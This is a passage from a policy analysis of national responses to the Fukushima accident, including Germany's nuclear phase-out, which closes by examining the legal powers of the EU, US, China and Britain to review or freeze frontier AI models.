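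Several other countries changed their plans for reasons that had little to do with safety. Vietnam had ordered two Russian reactors and kept to the plan after Fukushima, but cancelled it in November 2016. By then coal had become cheaper, and the government had lowered its forecast for growth in electricity use from 17–20% a year to 11%. In January 2015, after the oil price fell, Saudi Arabia delayed its nuclear programme to 2040.

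Still, the effects of economics and the accident are difficult to separate, because new safety requirements cost money. The Nuclear Energy Agency reports that China's new standards could add 10–20% to the cost of a reactor. In March 2015 Japanese companies decided to close five old, fairly small reactors because the upgrades would not pay for themselves. That was a commercial decision, but the upgrades were needed only because of Fukushima. The agency relied largely on news articles, press releases and what governments told it, so it probably somewhat underestimates the accident's effect where companies gave cost as their reason.

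### What happened after earlier accidents?

Some writers on nuclear accidents cite much larger effects. *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, associates Three Mile Island with a 72% decline in reactor construction worldwide. It also reports that countries were over 90% less likely to build nuclear plants after Chernobyl than before.

CNAS does not name the study behind these figures, but they probably come from *Splitting Atoms* (Fuhrmann 2012), which analysed reactor construction in 129 countries from 1965 to 2000. It used a logit model to estimate how the probability of a country building a reactor depended on several conditions at once, including its wealth, its dependence on imported energy and whether a major accident had happened. It found that accidents substantially reduced the probability of construction, especially in democracies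 and in countries that had not invested in nuclear power before.

If that is the source, the 72% is a decline in the probability of starting a reactor, not in the number of reactors. A country whose chance of starting one in a given year fell from 10% to 2.8% would show a 72% decline, whether it had been planning one reactor or six. The estimated effect of an accident in a model like this can also include the effects of other changes that happened around the same time, unless the model accounts for them separately.

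The nuclear industry was already in trouble before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Construction starts worldwide had been falling since 1977, according to *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (Csereklyei, 2013). The oil crisis of 1973–74 had slowed growth in electricity demand, and high interest rates had made large projects more expensive. Hultman and Koomey point out that 40% of all US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident.

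Csereklyei measured the capacity under construction in 31 countries from 1965 to 2009, allowing for how much energy each country used. The analysis showed no worldwide effect from Three Mile Island, but in the version published the next year, Csereklyei (2014) found a lasting effect in the United States. Chernobyl had a worldwide effect, which wore off in some regions after ten to thirty years.

Makarin and colleagues also found a large effect from Chernobyl, in preliminary work on the 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear plant. After 1986, the number of reactors the average country added each year, minus closures, fell by 0.3 to 0.7. The decline was 0.7 to 1.2 in democracies and at most 0.3 in other countries, where by one estimate there was no decline.

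Using operating reactors as the measure is a problem because reactors take years to build. Most of those that opened in the late 1980s had been under construction since before Chernobyl. A sudden drop in openings right after the accident would largely reflect the fall in construction starts after 1977, except where governments stopped plants that were nearly finished.

The same researchers suggest why an accident might have a lasting effect in a democracy. They compared US Congress members' votes with the donations those members received from fossil fuel companies. After Chernobyl, but not before, members tended to vote against nuclear power more often when they received more of this money. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that an accident makes existing opponents more persuasive.

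So the evidence for a worldwide effect is fairly good for Chernobyl but weak for Three Mile Island. CNAS's 72% is a poor basis for predicting what another accident would do. If Fukushima's effect lasts as long as Chernobyl's, it could persist in some countries until about 2040.

### Who kept building?

Fuhrmann expected countries without nuclear power to be the most easily deterred, and several were. Kuwait cancelled plans for four reactors, Thailand twice postponed its first reactor by three years, and Malaysia's programme fell behind schedule. But the United Arab Emirates started building its first reactor in July 2012, and Bangladesh went ahead with two. Russia agreed to lend Bangladesh 90% of the cost, which removed the lack of financing that had stopped many projects elsewhere.

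Russia's nuclear expansion at home slowed. The Nuclear Energy Agency attributes this to lower demand and the expense of building so many reactors at once, and does not mention safety. Abroad, the state company Rosatom won or pursued contracts in Bangladesh, India, Iran, Jordan and Kazakhstan, and often offered to supply fuel and take back the waste.

India's prime minister ordered a review, which found that the plants had "adequate provisions" but that some needed better protection against extreme events. The government then aimed for 23 gigawatts by 2022, although India had only 5.3 at the end of 2015. When the first reactor at the new Kudankulam plant was ready for fuel, protesters demonstrated nearby for 18 months. The reactor joined the grid in 2013. The Nuclear Energy Agency thinks a 2010 law did more to slow the programme. In some circumstances, the law let a plant's operator claim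 money from suppliers after an accident, so foreign companies hesitated to sell reactors to India.

Construction has since picked up, but in few countries. Chinese or Russian state companies were responsible for 44 of the 45 reactors started between 2020 and mid-2025, according to bne IntelliNews' *China, Russia dominate NPP new-builds, but global growth pace slowing*. Eleven reactors started construction in 2025, and in the last 40 years only 2009 and 2010 had more. The World Nuclear Association places nine of them in China and two in Russia, while the World Nuclear Industry Status Report lists one of the Russian two in South Korea. The American figure of six for China, cited earlier, is evidently based on a different count. Seven reactors closed in 2025 and three joined the grid.

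By August 2026 the world had 82 gigawatts of nuclear capacity under construction, about half of it in China. Construction starts are therefore roughly back to their level before Fukushima, but North America and Western Europe are building much less than people expected in 2010.

### Did the rules stay the same?

Many countries that kept nuclear power still required reactor owners to make safety improvements. South Korea planned upgrades costing about $1 billion over five years, mostly to protect against earthquakes and tsunamis. It had a little over 20 reactors, so this came to between $40 million and $50 million per reactor, close to what American owners spent. Pakistan's regulator told operators to make backup power last longer and improve their plans for severe accidents.

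Countries were less willing to accept international rules. In September 2011 the IAEA's member states adopted a non-binding Action Plan on Nuclear Safety with twelve groups of measures. It asked governments to reassess their plants and to invite IAEA experts to inspect at least one of them within three years. In June the agency's director general, Yukiya Amano, had proposed that its experts check one in ten of the world's reactors, chosen at random, but member states did not agree to this.

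An attempt to strengthen the main treaty, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, also failed. Switzerland proposed an amendment that would have required new plants to prevent large releases of radioactive material and older ones to move towards the same standard. In February 2015 the treaty's members adopted this aim in a political declaration instead.

Voluntary reviews had some influence. South Korea created a more independent regulator in October 2011, following advice from an IAEA mission. In 2015 another mission recommended that India guarantee its regulator's independence by law and inspect plants more often, but the IAEA could not make India do either.

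### Which countries changed their minds again?

Several governments that turned away from nuclear power have since reconsidered. South Korea was the slowest of them to turn away. Its government stood by nuclear power in 2011, though it later cut nuclear's planned share of generating capacity from about 40% to 29%. The public also learned that staff at the Kori plant had hidden a station blackout and that suppliers had forged safety documents. A popular film about a reactor accident came out in 2016. The next year, all seven main presidential candidates promised a phase-out, according to Jeremy Gordon, an energy industry consultant who reviewed the aftermath of Fukushima ten years later. The winner, Moon Jae-in, cancelled new plants, but his successor reversed the policy in 2022, after one presidential term.

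In France, President François Hollande's government decided to cut nuclear power from 75% of electricity to 50%. Gordon attributes this to the accident, the industry's poor business performance and Hollande's need for Green votes. President Emmanuel Macron delayed the target by ten years, and parliament abolished it in 2023. In 2025, Japan dropped its aim of reducing its dependence on nuclear power, the Swiss government proposed lifting its ban on new plants, and Italy's cabinet approved a draft law to allow nuclear power again.

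A change of policy doesn't necessarily keep plants open. Belgium repealed its phase-out law in May 2025 but still closed three reactors that year. Taiwan shut its last reactor in May 2025. Most voters in a referendum that August supported restarting it, but turnout was too low for the result to count.

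## Why did Germany close its reactors when others did not?

Germany also responded to Fukushima with a review. In March 2011 its government shut down the oldest reactors for three months and asked experts to check the country's nuclear plants. The experts judged the plants much safer than Japan's, but the government still decided to close them all.

Germany's main reasons for closing its reactors were probably in place before the accident. Germany had already passed one phase-out law, most people disliked the government's recent decision to weaken it, and renewable electricity was growing fast enough to make nuclear power look replaceable. Researchers who have compared Germany with other countries mostly agree that conditions like these mattered, but disagree about the influence of the media, public opinion and democratic institutions.

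### The first phase-out law and the 2010 extension

Germans began protesting against nuclear power in large numbers in the 1970s, and the Green Party grew out of that movement in the early 1980s. After the 1998 election, the party entered the federal government as the junior partner of the Social Democrats. The government agreed a phase-out with the electricity companies in 2000, and parliament made it law in 2002. According to Skea and colleagues, each plant could run for 32 years and then had to close. The law also prohibited new plants.

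This first phase-out moved slowly. By 2010 only two commercial plants had shut, and only one of those had shut because of the policy.

Angela Merkel's coalition of Christian Democrats and Liberals, which took office in 2009, extended the reactors' lives by eight to fourteen years in the autumn of 2010, about five months before Fukushima. The 17 reactors had a combined 67 years of permitted operation left, or about four years each, and the extension added 196. In a poll for the environment ministry, 63% of people opposed the extension and 25% supported it.

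When the tsunami struck, German parties were already fighting over a nuclear power policy that was less than six months old.

### From a three-month review to a phase-out

On 12 March 2011, the day after the tsunami, about 60,000 people formed a 27-mile human chain in the south-western state of Baden-Württemberg to protest against nuclear power. The organisers had planned it well before the accident, but Hoffman and Durlak (2016), in *The Shelf Life of a Socio-Technical Disaster*, think it would have been much smaller had the accident not happened. The state had an election due about two weeks later. Merkel's Christian Democrats had long governed it, and their state premier, Stefan Mappus, had strongly supported extending reactors' operating lives.

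Merkel at first reacted much as other leaders did. "We know how safe our plants are," she told reporters, adding that they did not face such a severe earthquake or wave. A few days later she said, "We can't simply continue as normal." On 14 March she announced a three-month moratorium on the extension, and the next day the government had the seven oldest reactors shut down. An eighth, Krümmel, was already out of service because of technical problems, so some accounts give the number as eight.

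This announcement did not commit Germany to a phase-out. Its three-month period was about as long as the NRC gave its task force, and two days later China imposed a freeze that was also meant to be temporary. The German measure was harsher in that it shut down operating reactors, though the newer ones kept running. In mid-March an observer could reasonably have expected the closed reactors to restart in the summer.

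The government gave the review to two bodies. The Reactor Safety Commission, a group of technical advisers, examined how each plant would cope with earthquakes, floods, long power cuts and loss of cooling water, and how well its staff had prepared for emergencies. It recommended no major policy change. Hoffman and Durlak compared its report with American and French ones and found little in it to suggest that Germany would decide differently.

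The other body was the Ethics Commission for a Safe Energy Supply. Its chairman, Klaus Töpfer, had been Germany's environment minister and head of the United Nations Environment Programme, and its members included Ulrich Beck, a sociologist known for his work on the risks of modern technology. The government asked it about the future of nuclear power in Germany, so it could consider whether the country should use the technology at all. At the end of May it recommended giving up nuclear power within a decade.

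The Ethics Commission accepted that the accident had not made German reactors more dangerous. But it thought the accident had weakened people's confidence in the experts' estimates, because it had happened in a technically advanced country and the wave had been higher than engineers had assumed. The Commission's report then made two rather different arguments.

One view was that society cannot manage nuclear risk the way it manages ordinary risks. If a road or building proves dangerous, engineers learn from the damage and improve the next one. The worst possible nuclear accident would cause harm with no clear limit in space or time, so nobody could responsibly wait to learn from it or weigh it against the benefits of cheap electricity. On this view, a country should reject the technology even if the chance of such an accident is very small.

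This argument is open to objections. Regulators in many countries did learn from Fukushima, and closing a reactor also does harm if coal or gas replaces it. Someone has to compare that harm with the risk of an accident, even if only roughly.

The other argument was that Germany had less risky ways to produce electricity, such as wind, solar and biomass, and could also use energy more efficiently. Skea and colleagues consider this the commission's main argument. It also seems the stronger one, because it can persuade people who think nuclear risks can be weighed like any others. But a government with few alternatives could accept the same reasoning and keep its reactors.

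After negotiating overnight with her coalition partners, Merkel announced the phase-out on 30 May, before the three-month moratorium had ended and before the EU stress tests had begun. On 30 June the Bundestag, the federal parliament, approved the phase-out by 513 votes to 79. The seven oldest reactors and Krümmel would never restart, and the other nine received closing dates, the last at the end of 2022.

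This was a very large change from the policy of 2010 but a fairly small one from the law of 2002. Skea and colleagues describe it as more or less a return to the earlier phase-out. However, it closed eight reactors immediately and set firm closing dates for the others. Perhaps more importantly, all the major parties now supported it, so the electricity companies could no longer hope that the next government would keep their plants open.

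### How much did the state election matter?

Critics of the phase-out often attribute it to the state election in Baden-Württemberg. Merkel's Christian Democrats had reason to worry about the election, and the moratorium took effect about two weeks before the vote. The Greens then made large gains, and the Christian Democrats lost control of the state government.

The election's timing explains the moratorium better than it explains the phase-out. By the end of May the election was two months past, and the government could have let the moratorium expire and restarted the reactors. Skea and colleagues report that Christian Democrat leaders also feared that supporting nuclear power would rule out future coalitions with the Greens, a motive that still applied after the election.

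An election was not enough by itself either. France elected François Hollande president in 2012 on a promise to use less nuclear power, but its reactors kept running. The German opposition could make a much easier demand, that the government restore a law that had been in force until the previous autumn.

### The last closures

Germany could act quickly partly because it could replace the electricity. Closing the eight reactors cut output by about 32 terawatt-hours in 2011. Growth in renewables made up 60% of this and lower net exports the rest, according to Skea and colleagues. Germany still exported more electricity than it imported. Its fossil-fuel generation fell slightly but would presumably have fallen further if the reactors had kept running, so the phase-out still harmed the climate.

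The phase-out came under the most pressure in 2022, when Russia cut its gas deliveries after invading Ukraine and energy prices rose sharply. The government, which now included the Greens, let the three remaining reactors run a little past their closing date on the fuel they already had, but ordered no more. The reactors shut in April 2023, almost twelve years after the vote.

According to *Same events, different trajectories* (Dei, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026), German polls showed growing opposition to a complete phase-out in 2023 and majorities for a return to nuclear power in 2024 and 2025. The Bundestag set up a committee to investigate how the government had handled the decision, but the closed reactors have not reopened.

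Japan also planned to phase out nuclear power, but a new government had dropped the plan by April 2014. In the summer of 2012, the previous government offered the public three options for nuclear power's share of electricity in 2030: 0%, 15%, or 20–25%. It then held a national debate that included a deliberative poll, in which a random sample of people spent a weekend discussing the choice. Support for ending nuclear power rose as the participants learned more. In September the government set a goal of closing all reactors in the 2030s, but it never approved the strategy as a full cabinet decision.

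In both countries, then, the government asked whether to keep nuclear power, and the answer was no. Britain's narrow technical review did not consider nuclear power's place in the country's energy supply. The question put to a review may largely decide its outcome, but governments also choose the question, often with an outcome in mind. Supporters of nuclear power in Germany complained that Merkel had created the Ethics Commission to justify a decision already made, and Hoffman and Durlak think there is probably some truth in this. The commission may therefore have done more to give the government political cover than to change anyone's mind.

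The difference between Germany and Japan is easier to explain. Germany wrote its phase-out into law with the support of every major party and had other sources of electricity, while Japan had neither advantage.

### Conditions before the accident

Dei and colleagues compared how France, Britain, Germany and Italy responded to the oil crisis of the 1970s, to Chernobyl and to Fukushima. They collected 266 documents, including academic papers, official reports and news articles, coded them by theme, and checked the results in two workshops with nuclear experts.

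Dei and colleagues' central idea is momentum, a term from the historian Thomas Hughes. A large technical system gathers momentum as companies invest in it, workers train for it, and ministries and universities organise around it, and it then becomes hard to redirect. They list 21 factors that contribute to momentum, including political support, public money, skilled workers and favourable media coverage. They conclude that the state of these factors before an accident matters more than the accident itself. France had state-owned companies and a centralised government committed to nuclear power, whereas a 2002 law had already weakened Germany's nuclear industry.

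The British nuclear industry began a media campaign in 2003 to present nuclear power as a way to fight climate change, and British governments then promoted it together with renewables. German politicians increasingly treated it as a competitor to renewables. Britons worried about the climate therefore had a reason to accept new reactors, while many Germans did not see climate change as a reason to do so.

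This account fits the German chronology well, but the study cannot show which of the 21 factors mattered, because with only four countries, many combinations of factors would explain the outcomes equally well. The reasoning may also be circular, since researchers who know that France kept its reactors can easily find signs that its system was strong. A fairer test would have people score every country on the 21 factors as they stood in early 2011, preferably without knowing what happened next, and then compare the scores with the outcomes.

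The study's view of democracy also deserves some caution. Dei and colleagues are industrial engineers with long experience in the nuclear sector, and they suggest that elements of direct democracy in Italy and Germany let fear influence policy. That describes Italy, which held referendums, better than Germany, where parliament decided. Momentum can also keep a nuclear programme going regardless of its merits, and Dei and colleagues acknowledge that France's closed, centralised system had serious faults. For example, the reactor manufacturer falsified quality records for important components at its Le Creusot forge.

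Bernardi, Morales and colleagues (2018), in *The effects of the Fukushima disaster on nuclear energy debates and policies*, used a larger group of twelve established democracies. They followed news agency reports, opinion surveys, legislation, parliamentary records and newspaper editorials for two years after the accident. They propose that an accident is more likely to change policy when three things coincide:

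- Opponents of the policy protest intensely.
- The general public agrees with them.
- Major political allies support them.

Bernardi and colleagues also propose that intense protest is more likely where opponents can build on an existing debate and existing organisations. Germany met all these conditions. Its nuclear opponents had already planned a protest, had a recent and unpopular decision to attack, and had two large parties on their side. But Bernardi and colleagues offer these as hypotheses for others to test, because they developed them from the twelve countries and so cannot use those countries to confirm them.

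Skea and colleagues compared Britain, Germany and Japan, and rated each country on conditions that might lead it to keep or reject nuclear power. The ratings are their own judgement. These are some of them:

| Condition | Japan | Germany | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need for secure energy supplies | High | Medium | Low |
| Strength of the anti-nuclear movement | Low | High | Medium |
| Perceived availability of alternatives | Low | High | Low |
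| Connections to other countries' grids | Low | High | Low |
| Sensitivity to nuclear accidents and weapons | High | High | Low |
| Independence of the safety regulator | Low | High | High |
| Plans for a phase-out | Yes | Yes | No |

Greater need for nuclear power (the first row) did not go with greater commitment to it. Japan needed it most and Britain least, but in 2012 Britain was the only one of the three clearly committed to building more. Only Germany rates high on the strength of its anti-nuclear movement, its alternatives to nuclear power and its connections to other grids. Any of these could explain why it moved fastest, but three countries are too few to show how much each one mattered.

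In the last row, Japan's "yes" seems to refer to the plan of September 2012, because before the accident Japan planned to expand nuclear power. The 2012 plan was part of the response to the accident, so it can't also be a cause of that response. Such comparisons also depend heavily on their date. In 2013 it made sense to ask why Japan and Germany had both decided on a phase-out, but by 2014 only Germany still had one.

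### Near or distant?

Hoffman and Durlak analysed how official reports in the United States, France and Germany explained the accident. They argue that American and French officials put "symbolic distance" between Fukushima and their own plants by blaming an extreme natural event that was unlikely at home, and by treating the accident as a technical problem that better equipment could solve. In Germany, protesters, newspapers and the Ethics Commission made the accident seem close.

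Hoffman and Durlak name three things that allowed Germany to close its reactors. The first was a renewable energy industry ready to replace nuclear power, having doubled its share of the German supply from 10% to 20% between 2005 and 2011. The second was a sense of kinship with Japan, based on more than a century of political and cultural ties. The third was the Ethics Commission's clear moral message.

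The kinship argument is weak in this form. Skea and colleagues set it aside because it had not been prominent in the general discussion, and the United States also had close ties to Japan without deciding on a phase-out. A narrower version, based on Japan's advanced technology, is more plausible. The day after the earthquake, two leaders of the Greens said the accident proved that nuclear power was uncontrollable even in a "high-tech country" like Japan. French officials had blamed Chernobyl on Soviet mismanagement and inferior technology, an explanation that was harder to apply to Japan. But France and the United States were high-tech countries too, so politicians there could have drawn the same comparison. German politicians probably used it more because they were already arguing about nuclear power.

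The media evidence is also hard to interpret. Hoffman and Durlak cite a count of newspaper stories from 28 February to 10 April 2011, which found 211 German stories about German nuclear plants and 50 French stories about French ones. The German coverage may have put pressure on the government. But most of that period came after the government had shut down seven reactors, so the shutdown itself caused some of the coverage.

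Hoffman and Durlak are probably too dismissive of the safety reviews, which they call "fantasy documents", a sociologist's term for plans that serve to justify a risky activity rather than prepare for accidents. The American task force did reassure the public, but its recommendations also led to new safety equipment at every plant.

### Public opinion and democratic institutions

If Germany acted because its public was unusually shocked, surveys taken soon after the accident should help to show that shock. Latré, Perko and Thijssen (2017), in *Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident*, analysed a poll of about 23,000 people in 41 countries, taken between 21 March and 10 April 2011. Interviewers asked respondents for their current view of nuclear energy and the view they had held before the earthquake.

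Support for nuclear power fell more in countries that were closer to Japan or were building new reactors. Press freedom and existing use of nuclear power made no difference. Germany was far from Japan and was not building any reactors, so by these results its drop should not have been especially large. Skea and colleagues likewise report that Germans' general attitude to nuclear power changed only slightly, because they had never liked it much. Over a longer period, however, they had come to think it less necessary. In 1991, 60% expected nuclear power to be a major energy source in thirty years, but by 2004 only 26% did.

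An earlier study of the same poll had found the opposite, that support fell more in countries farther from Japan. Latré and colleagues attribute the difference to the statistical model. People in one country share the same press laws and the same distance from Fukushima, so a poll of 23,000 people in 41 countries provides only 41 observations of a national condition. A model that treats every respondent as a separate test is too likely to show national effects. People may also misremember what they thought before the accident, and no model can correct for that.

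Latré and colleagues conclude that national context had a limited effect on opinion. *The Fukushima accident and public perceptions about nuclear power around the globe* (2018) gives history more weight. It sorts 23 countries by their pattern of "cultural memory" and finds that three factors explain the changes in opinion fairly well: how a country responded to earlier nuclear incidents, whether it had taken part in the nuclear renaissance, and how far its people had accepted nuclear power over the long term. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Latré and colleagues mostly tested present conditions, such as press freedom, not countries' past experience.

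Public opinion is only part of the explanation, because governments respond to it differently. A regression on 90 countries tested whether institutions might account for this. Changes in nuclear programmes were negatively correlated with "voice and accountability", a measure of how far citizens can choose and criticise their government. Media openness and political stability were positively related to nuclear decisions.

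This result can be read in two ways, depending on how policy change was scored. If a higher score means any change in policy, accountable governments were more likely to keep their existing policies. If it means expansion of nuclear power, they were more likely to cut back, which would fit the German case and earlier findings that accidents deter reactor construction most in democracies.

The opposite signs for accountability and media openness are another reason for caution. Countries with accountable governments usually have open media too, so a regression has to separate the two effects using the few countries where the measures differ, and it can easily give one of them a misleading sign. The result therefore doesn't settle whether democracy makes a phase-out more likely.

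### How likely was a phase-out?

Almost by definition, the countries that kept nuclear power reviewed their plants and then continued, since a country whose review ended in a phase-out would not be in the group. Germany was also conducting a temporary review in April 2011, and it is excluded only because of how that review ended. An estimate of how often reviews lead back to normal operation should therefore cover every country that had reactors at the time of the accident, including those that later gave them up.

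Studies that choose countries by their outcomes have a similar problem. Chien (2013), in *Policy Change or Policy Intractability in Post-Crisis Landscape*, compared three places that changed their nuclear policy after Fukushima (Switzerland, Taiwan and Italy) with three that did not (the United States, France and India). Chien concludes that crises often fail to change policy, but these cases can't show how common change was, because Chien chose three of each kind. The comparison is still a sensible way to look for causes. Hoffman and Durlak, and Dei and colleagues, also chose countries partly because their responses differed.

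About 29 countries other than Japan, counting Taiwan, had working reactors in March 2011. Four of them turned towards a phase-out after the accident: Germany, Belgium, Taiwan and Switzerland. The lower house of the Swiss parliament voted 101 to 54 in June 2011 to give up nuclear power by 2034.

| Group of countries | How many turned to a phase-out |
|---|---|
| Countries that kept nuclear power | None, by definition |
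| Hoffman and Durlak's three countries | 1 of 3 |
| Chien's six cases | 3 of 6 changed policy, by design |
| All countries with reactors except Japan | About 4 of 29 |

On this count, about 14% of the countries turned to a phase-out, which agrees with the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's finding that most countries kept their policies. The share would be 7% if it included only Germany and Taiwan, the two that have closed all their reactors. Adding South Korea, which announced a phase-out in 2017 and later dropped it, would raise the share from 14% to 17%. Italy isn't counted because it had no reactors in 2011.

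The number of phase-outs is also small. If the 29 countries had decided independently, 4 phase-outs would be compatible with an underlying chance of anywhere from about 4% to 32%. But their decisions were not independent, because they all reacted to the same accident and governments watched what their neighbours did. Three of the four phase-outs were in Western Europe, in Germany and two countries that border it. A different accident might have led to a different share of phase-outs, and 29 reactions to one accident are little help in estimating how much that share would vary.

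An average for all countries also hides large differences between them. Germany and Belgium both had plans to close their reactors before 2011, so for them a phase-out meant returning to an old policy or speeding one up. A phase-out was probably much less likely in a country like the United States, where the government had no such plan and Hoffman and Durlak found no sign that officials considered producing less nuclear power. To measure how much an earlier phase-out plan matters, researchers would have to include countries that once had such a plan but kept their reactors.

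## Which governments could order an AI review or freeze today?

The nuclear reviews of 2011 relied on regulators that had licensed every plant, knew where it was and in most cases could order its owner to shut it. No government has all three of these advantages with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The EU and China can take a model off their own markets. The United States has used export law to get a similar result, though the legal basis is disputed, and Britain has no specific power to remove a model. None of the four has a law written to stop a company from training a new model.

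### Four things a government could stop

To train a model, a company runs huge amounts of data through thousands of specialised chips, often for months. This sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The company may then release the model by letting people send it requests over the internet or by publishing the weights so anyone can run a copy. A government could intervene at four points, which roughly match the four in nuclear power.

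| Nuclear power | AI | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Running reactors | Models in use | Other people may have copies and can run them elsewhere |
| Reactors under construction | Training under way | The company can save a half-trained model and finish it later, or in another country |
| Licence applications | New releases | Most companies need no licence, and they can use an unreleased model themselves |
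| Approval of new projects | New training runs and data centres | The same data centre can train new models, run old ones and serve other customers |

In practice, the lack of a licence requirement matters most. In 2011 China froze new reactors by not approving them, which was enough because nobody could build one without permission. To impose a freeze where AI companies need no permission, a government has to issue a prohibition under a law that allows one.

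A prohibition can achieve less once a company has published a model's weights, because nobody can retrieve all the copies. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can still cut off every user. Stopping work in one country may also achieve little if a competitor elsewhere carries on. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

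A freeze on AI training would also affect companies almost at once. China's nineteen-month freeze hardly affected its nuclear capacity, because reactors take years to build, but a freeze of that length would outlast most AI training runs.

### The European Union

The European Commission has more power over AI than it had over reactors in 2011, when it could not close a plant. The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and the Commission supervises their developers directly through its AI Office. It has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

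Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers of increasing severity:

1. The AI Office can demand documents from a developer.
2. It can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.
3. It can request that the developer reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it.

The Commission can fine a company that refuses such a request up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

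The Commission could begin a review without first finding that a company had broken the law. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office may evaluate the most capable models to investigate "systemic risks", especially after an alert from its scientific panel. A disaster abroad could prompt such an alert even if it involved a different company's model. Article 93 lets the Commission request safety measures if the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern, and request a restriction or recall "where necessary and appropriate".

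An emergency freeze would be harder. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which set out the Commission's procedural rules in July, lets it urgently keep a model off the market if there is a risk of serious damage. But the Commission must first make a prima facie finding, based on an initial look at the evidence, that the developer has infringed the Act. It could therefore act quickly against one suspect company, but would struggle to justify suspending every new model while it worked out what had gone wrong abroad.

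The Commission's power over training is weaker still. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market (gdpr.blog.hu, 2024). Yet developers must tell the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, according to its guide, *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. So officials may know about a training run that they have no clear power to stop. They could argue that the developer must also reduce risks arising from development, but that duty falls well short of an explicit power to halt the work. Much of the training also takes place in the United States and China, where the Commission has no automatic right to send inspectors.

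The AI Office is also small. In July 2026 it had 145 staff, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance (Soares 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Even China's understaffed nuclear regulator had about 1,000 in early 2011. The comparison is rough because there are far fewer frontier developers than nuclear plants, but the AI Office would still have trouble reviewing all the developers at once, especially since Christoph finds that few independent evaluators are qualified to help.

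### The United States

Most leading Western AI developers are American, so the American government's powers matter most for a halt. The United States has no general licensing law for AI. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* concluded in 2024 that robust oversight would almost certainly need new legislation.

US federal testing before release is officially voluntary. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which told officials to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking ability. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing.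 Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the president could not have imposed it without a statute authorising it.

The administration finalised the framework in August but did not publish it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported. Conner (2026) says in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still secret in mid-October. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, because companies have seen what may happen if they refuse. The centre is a progressive think tank and a firm critic of Trump, but its argument doesn't depend on the president's motives, since a company that fears export controls may well treat a request as an order.

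Export controls are the US government's quickest tool. The Commerce Department can require a licence for a particular export by sending the company an "is informed" letter. In June 2026 it sent one to Anthropic about two AI models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company needed a licence to export or transfer them to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone, presumably because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign. The department lifted the requirement after 18 days. S&P Global (2026) reported that an official later told Congress the decision had not needed a review by other agencies.

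It is unclear whether the law allows this. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but only if the company "releases" the technology. Someone who sends Fable a question receives an answer but never sees the weights or source code. The department has also traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

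The government could reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The essay answers that engineers can sometimes reconstruct ordinary software's source code from the finished program, but the rules do not treat giving that program to a foreigner in the United States as an export of this kind. This seems a good argument against controlling access, though it has less force against controlling the weights, since anyone who receives those has the model itself.

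Other statutes do not seem to offer a firmer legal basis. A May 2026 article in Lawfare, another legal journal, considered whether the president could order companies to submit models for vetting. It quickly rejected emergency economic powers and communications law, which left the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law for directing private industry towards national defence. The US Constitution may also be an obstacle. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that limits on publishing a model or giving access to it would be a "prior restraint", a ban on speech in advance, which American courts rarely permit. The same argument would apply to a system for classifying AI research as secret.

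The US government has firmer control over chips. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced limits on remote use of advanced chips through data centres in third countries, to match existing limits on shipping the chips. Such rules could obstruct new training runs abroad, but they don't stop an American company from training a model in the United States.

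California and New York have passed laws on frontier models, as the law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes. California's 2025 law requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but creates no licence that the state could suspend. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, describes a bipartisan House draft that would override state AI laws for three years.

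Another bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced in July, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to cut off users or shut a model down after a "covered incident". Such incidents include cases where a model's unintended conduct kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of damage. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to $20 million a day.

But the bill is poorly suited to a disaster abroad. The secretary could give orders only to the company involved in the incident, so an accident with a Chinese model would give the secretary no power over American companies that weren't involved. The actions listed in the bill also apply to running models, not training them. A nuclear equivalent would let a regulator close Fukushima but not inspect or suspend similar plants elsewhere.

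### China and Britain

China's rules come closest to a licensing system. Seven government bodies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued interim measures on generative AI in 2023. A company whose public service could influence opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, officials review large public chatbots before launch, so they could delay new releases by not accepting filings. They can also order a company that seriously breaks the rules to suspend its service.

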